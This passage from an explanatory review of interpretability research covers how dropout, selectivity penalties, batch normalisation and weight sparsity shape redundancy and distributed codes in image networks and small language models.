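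This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure how many units each feature occupied. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have had fewer features because they learned less. Comparing only networks that solved all the problems equally well would help test this. The feature count F also depends on the design of the autoencoder, so comparing F between networks measured in the same way is safer than treating it as the true number of features.

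### A wide network with almost no effect

Nanda and colleagues expected dropout to increase diffused redundancy, the share of a layer's units that a newly trained probe can do without. They trained eight versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with dropout rates from 10% to 80% in the last hidden layer, and a ninth with a penalty on correlations between units. Neither dropout nor the penalty changed diffused redundancy much on any of the four datasets they tested.

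This seems to conflict with the other results:

| Study | Units in the layer | What the researchers measured | Effect of dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutknecht and colleagues | 5 | Vulnerability and redundancy | Vulnerability fell about a hundredfold; redundancy rose moderately in one layer |
| Proca and colleagues | 10 | Redundancy between pairs of units | Rose |
| Bereska and colleagues | 16–128 | Effective features | Fell by up to 50% |
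| Zhang and Xu | 1,000 | Orientations of input weights | Fell to a few |
| Morcos and colleagues | 2,048 | Accuracy after removing units | Robust at least up to the dropout rate |
| Nanda and colleagues | 2,048 | Units a new probe can do without | Almost none |

Width explains part of the conflict. A layer with 2,048 units has plenty of redundancy without dropout, and Bereska and colleagues found weaker effects in wider networks. But Zhang and Xu found a strong effect with 1,000 units. The measure reaching its limit also can't fully explain the lack of an effect in ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-50 could lose 90% of its units on CIFAR-10, which leaves little room for an increase, but it could lose only 20% on the flower dataset.

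The difference in measures probably matters more. Dropout trains the network's own output layer to work with missing units, but diffused redundancy depends only on what a new probe can extract. Dropout could therefore make a network much more robust to missing units without changing its diffused redundancy score.

Copying can even lower diffused redundancy. In the earlier example with two features, s and t, any two of the four units were enough to recover both. If dropout turned these units into two copies of s and two copies of t, only four of the six possible pairs would be enough, because the other two would contain the same feature twice. An unchanged score therefore doesn't rule out copying.

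Testing the same networks in several ways could reconcile the experiments. One could remove random units from the eight versions of ResNet-50 while keeping the original output weights, as Doimo and colleagues did with other networks. One could also count the units whose input weights nearly match another unit's. If robustness rose with the dropout rate but the number of near-copies did not, dropout would have made the network less dependent on particular units without duplicating them.

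### Penalising class selectivity

Dropout affects many properties of a network at once. Leavitt and Morcos changed one property more directly by adding class selectivity to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss − α × average selectivity

They averaged selectivity within each layer first and then across layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They exempted the output layer because it has to distinguish the classes. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting.

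These are the results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The third column shows how much more strongly a unit of average selectivity responds to its preferred class than to the others.

| α | Average selectivity | Response to preferred class | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.1 times as strong | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times as strong | 53.6% |
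| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times as strong | Not significantly different from α = 0 |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third improved accuracy by two percentage points. Accuracy fell below its original level only when selectivity was below about 0.10. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, dividing average selectivity by 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and dividing it by about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In VGG-16, dividing it by ten lowered accuracy by about 1%.

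Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive α and was only about 25% at α = 5. A unit that hardly ever responds can easily have a high selectivity index, but the reward did not simply silence most units. At a level of α that already reduced accuracy, most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs.

A network could also evade the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to other directions. Suppose one unit responds only to dogs and another only to cars. If training replaced them with the sum and the difference of their activations, neither unit would be specific to dogs or cars, but a weighted combination of the two would still pick out each class. The researchers checked for this in two ways:

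- They compared layers using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores differences that a rotation or other reversible linear change could produce. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than rotate the code.
- They searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, although it stayed above the selectivity of the units themselves.

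The maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. These layers apparently kept directions that separated the classes even when their individual units did not. This fits the distribution claim well, because information about a class remains available, but only from several units together.

These experiments show that image networks can classify well without class-selective units in their hidden layers. The penalty would have little effect on units for simpler concepts that many classes share, such as fur or wheels, so the experiments don't show whether networks need those units.

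### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, a common training method, has a similar effect, though it wasn't designed to. It rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread over a small group of training examples. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it. The networks with batch normalisation had much less selective units and lost much less accuracy when units were removed. Their units also had more mutual information with the class, so a typical unit carried information about several classes instead of responding mainly to one.

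This fits the idea that spreading information over more units makes a network less fragile. But batch normalisation also changes how quickly and smoothly a network learns, so the lower selectivity may not be what made these networks robust. Researchers could test this more cleanly with the selectivity penalty, by measuring how well networks tolerate damage at each value of α.

### Selective units early in training

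Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why image networks develop class-selective units if they don't need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet, dividing most of the network into four successive modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell quickly over three to five epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

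In the first and third modules, removing units in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective, did more damage in the early epochs than later in training. Removing random units did about the same damage throughout and was always more harmful than removing selective ones. In the last module, selective units remained important until the end of training.

The researchers then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and intermediate modules at different times. Networks penalized from the start ended up significantly less accurate than ordinary networks. When the penalty began after five epochs, final accuracy was almost unaffected. Ablating selective units at the end of training would therefore miss their main contribution, which was to help the network learn.

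Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units begin as crude shortcuts. Early in training, the first and last modules have similar representations, so a late layer may be able to use class information directly from an early one. The similarity fades after a few epochs, which fits this explanation, but they did not test whether the similarity causes the selectivity.

The finding that an early penalty does harm seems to conflict with the improvement in ResNet-18, where the penalty also applied from the start. The later study used a larger network and the full ImageNet dataset, and it did not penalize the last module. The strength of the penalty may also matter. Until someone varies these factors separately, the safest conclusion is that a trained network can usually do without much of its class selectivity, but some networks may need it while they learn.

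### Forcing most weights to zero

Unlike the selectivity penalty, which pushes a network away from a local code, the training method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) pushes language models towards one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

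A neuron in such a model can read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream and write to only a few. Spreading a concept over many neurons would take many connections, and the model has a limited number.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the rest of the model contained no effective backup.

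One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. One neuron in the first feed-forward block detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

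The whole circuit has nine connections, and its two neurons look like a local code.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests they may use a similar method even though their circuits are much larger.

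Sparse weights did not eliminate redundancy or distributed codes. In the bracket circuit, three coordinates of the residual stream all detect opening brackets. The researchers sometimes merged such apparent duplicates by hand. In more complex tasks, concepts were often "still smeared across a number of nodes" that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

The researchers also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps that translated between their activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model was then much more likely to produce the other type of mark. A single coordinate in the sparse model therefore corresponded to a direction in the dense model. This supports the direction claim for one simple factor, but the maps were trained to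 find such correspondences, and a second test had a weaker effect.

### Necessary or only efficient

The sparse models show that a language model doesn't need a dense, widely distributed code for simple tasks. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

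This fits Hinton and colleagues' original argument that distributed codes are efficient. It would also explain why ordinary training produces them even though the loss has no term that favors them. A dense model can easily use each neuron for many purposes, while a sparse model needs more neurons to keep those purposes separate.

However, the extra computation doesn't directly measure how much computation distributed codes save. Current hardware multiplies dense matrices much more efficiently than matrices that are mostly zeros, and the training method left many neurons permanently inactive. Better methods could reduce the extra computation without making the code more distributed. Gao and colleagues also tested only simple tasks in small models, so it is unknown whether a local code would be enough for harder ones.
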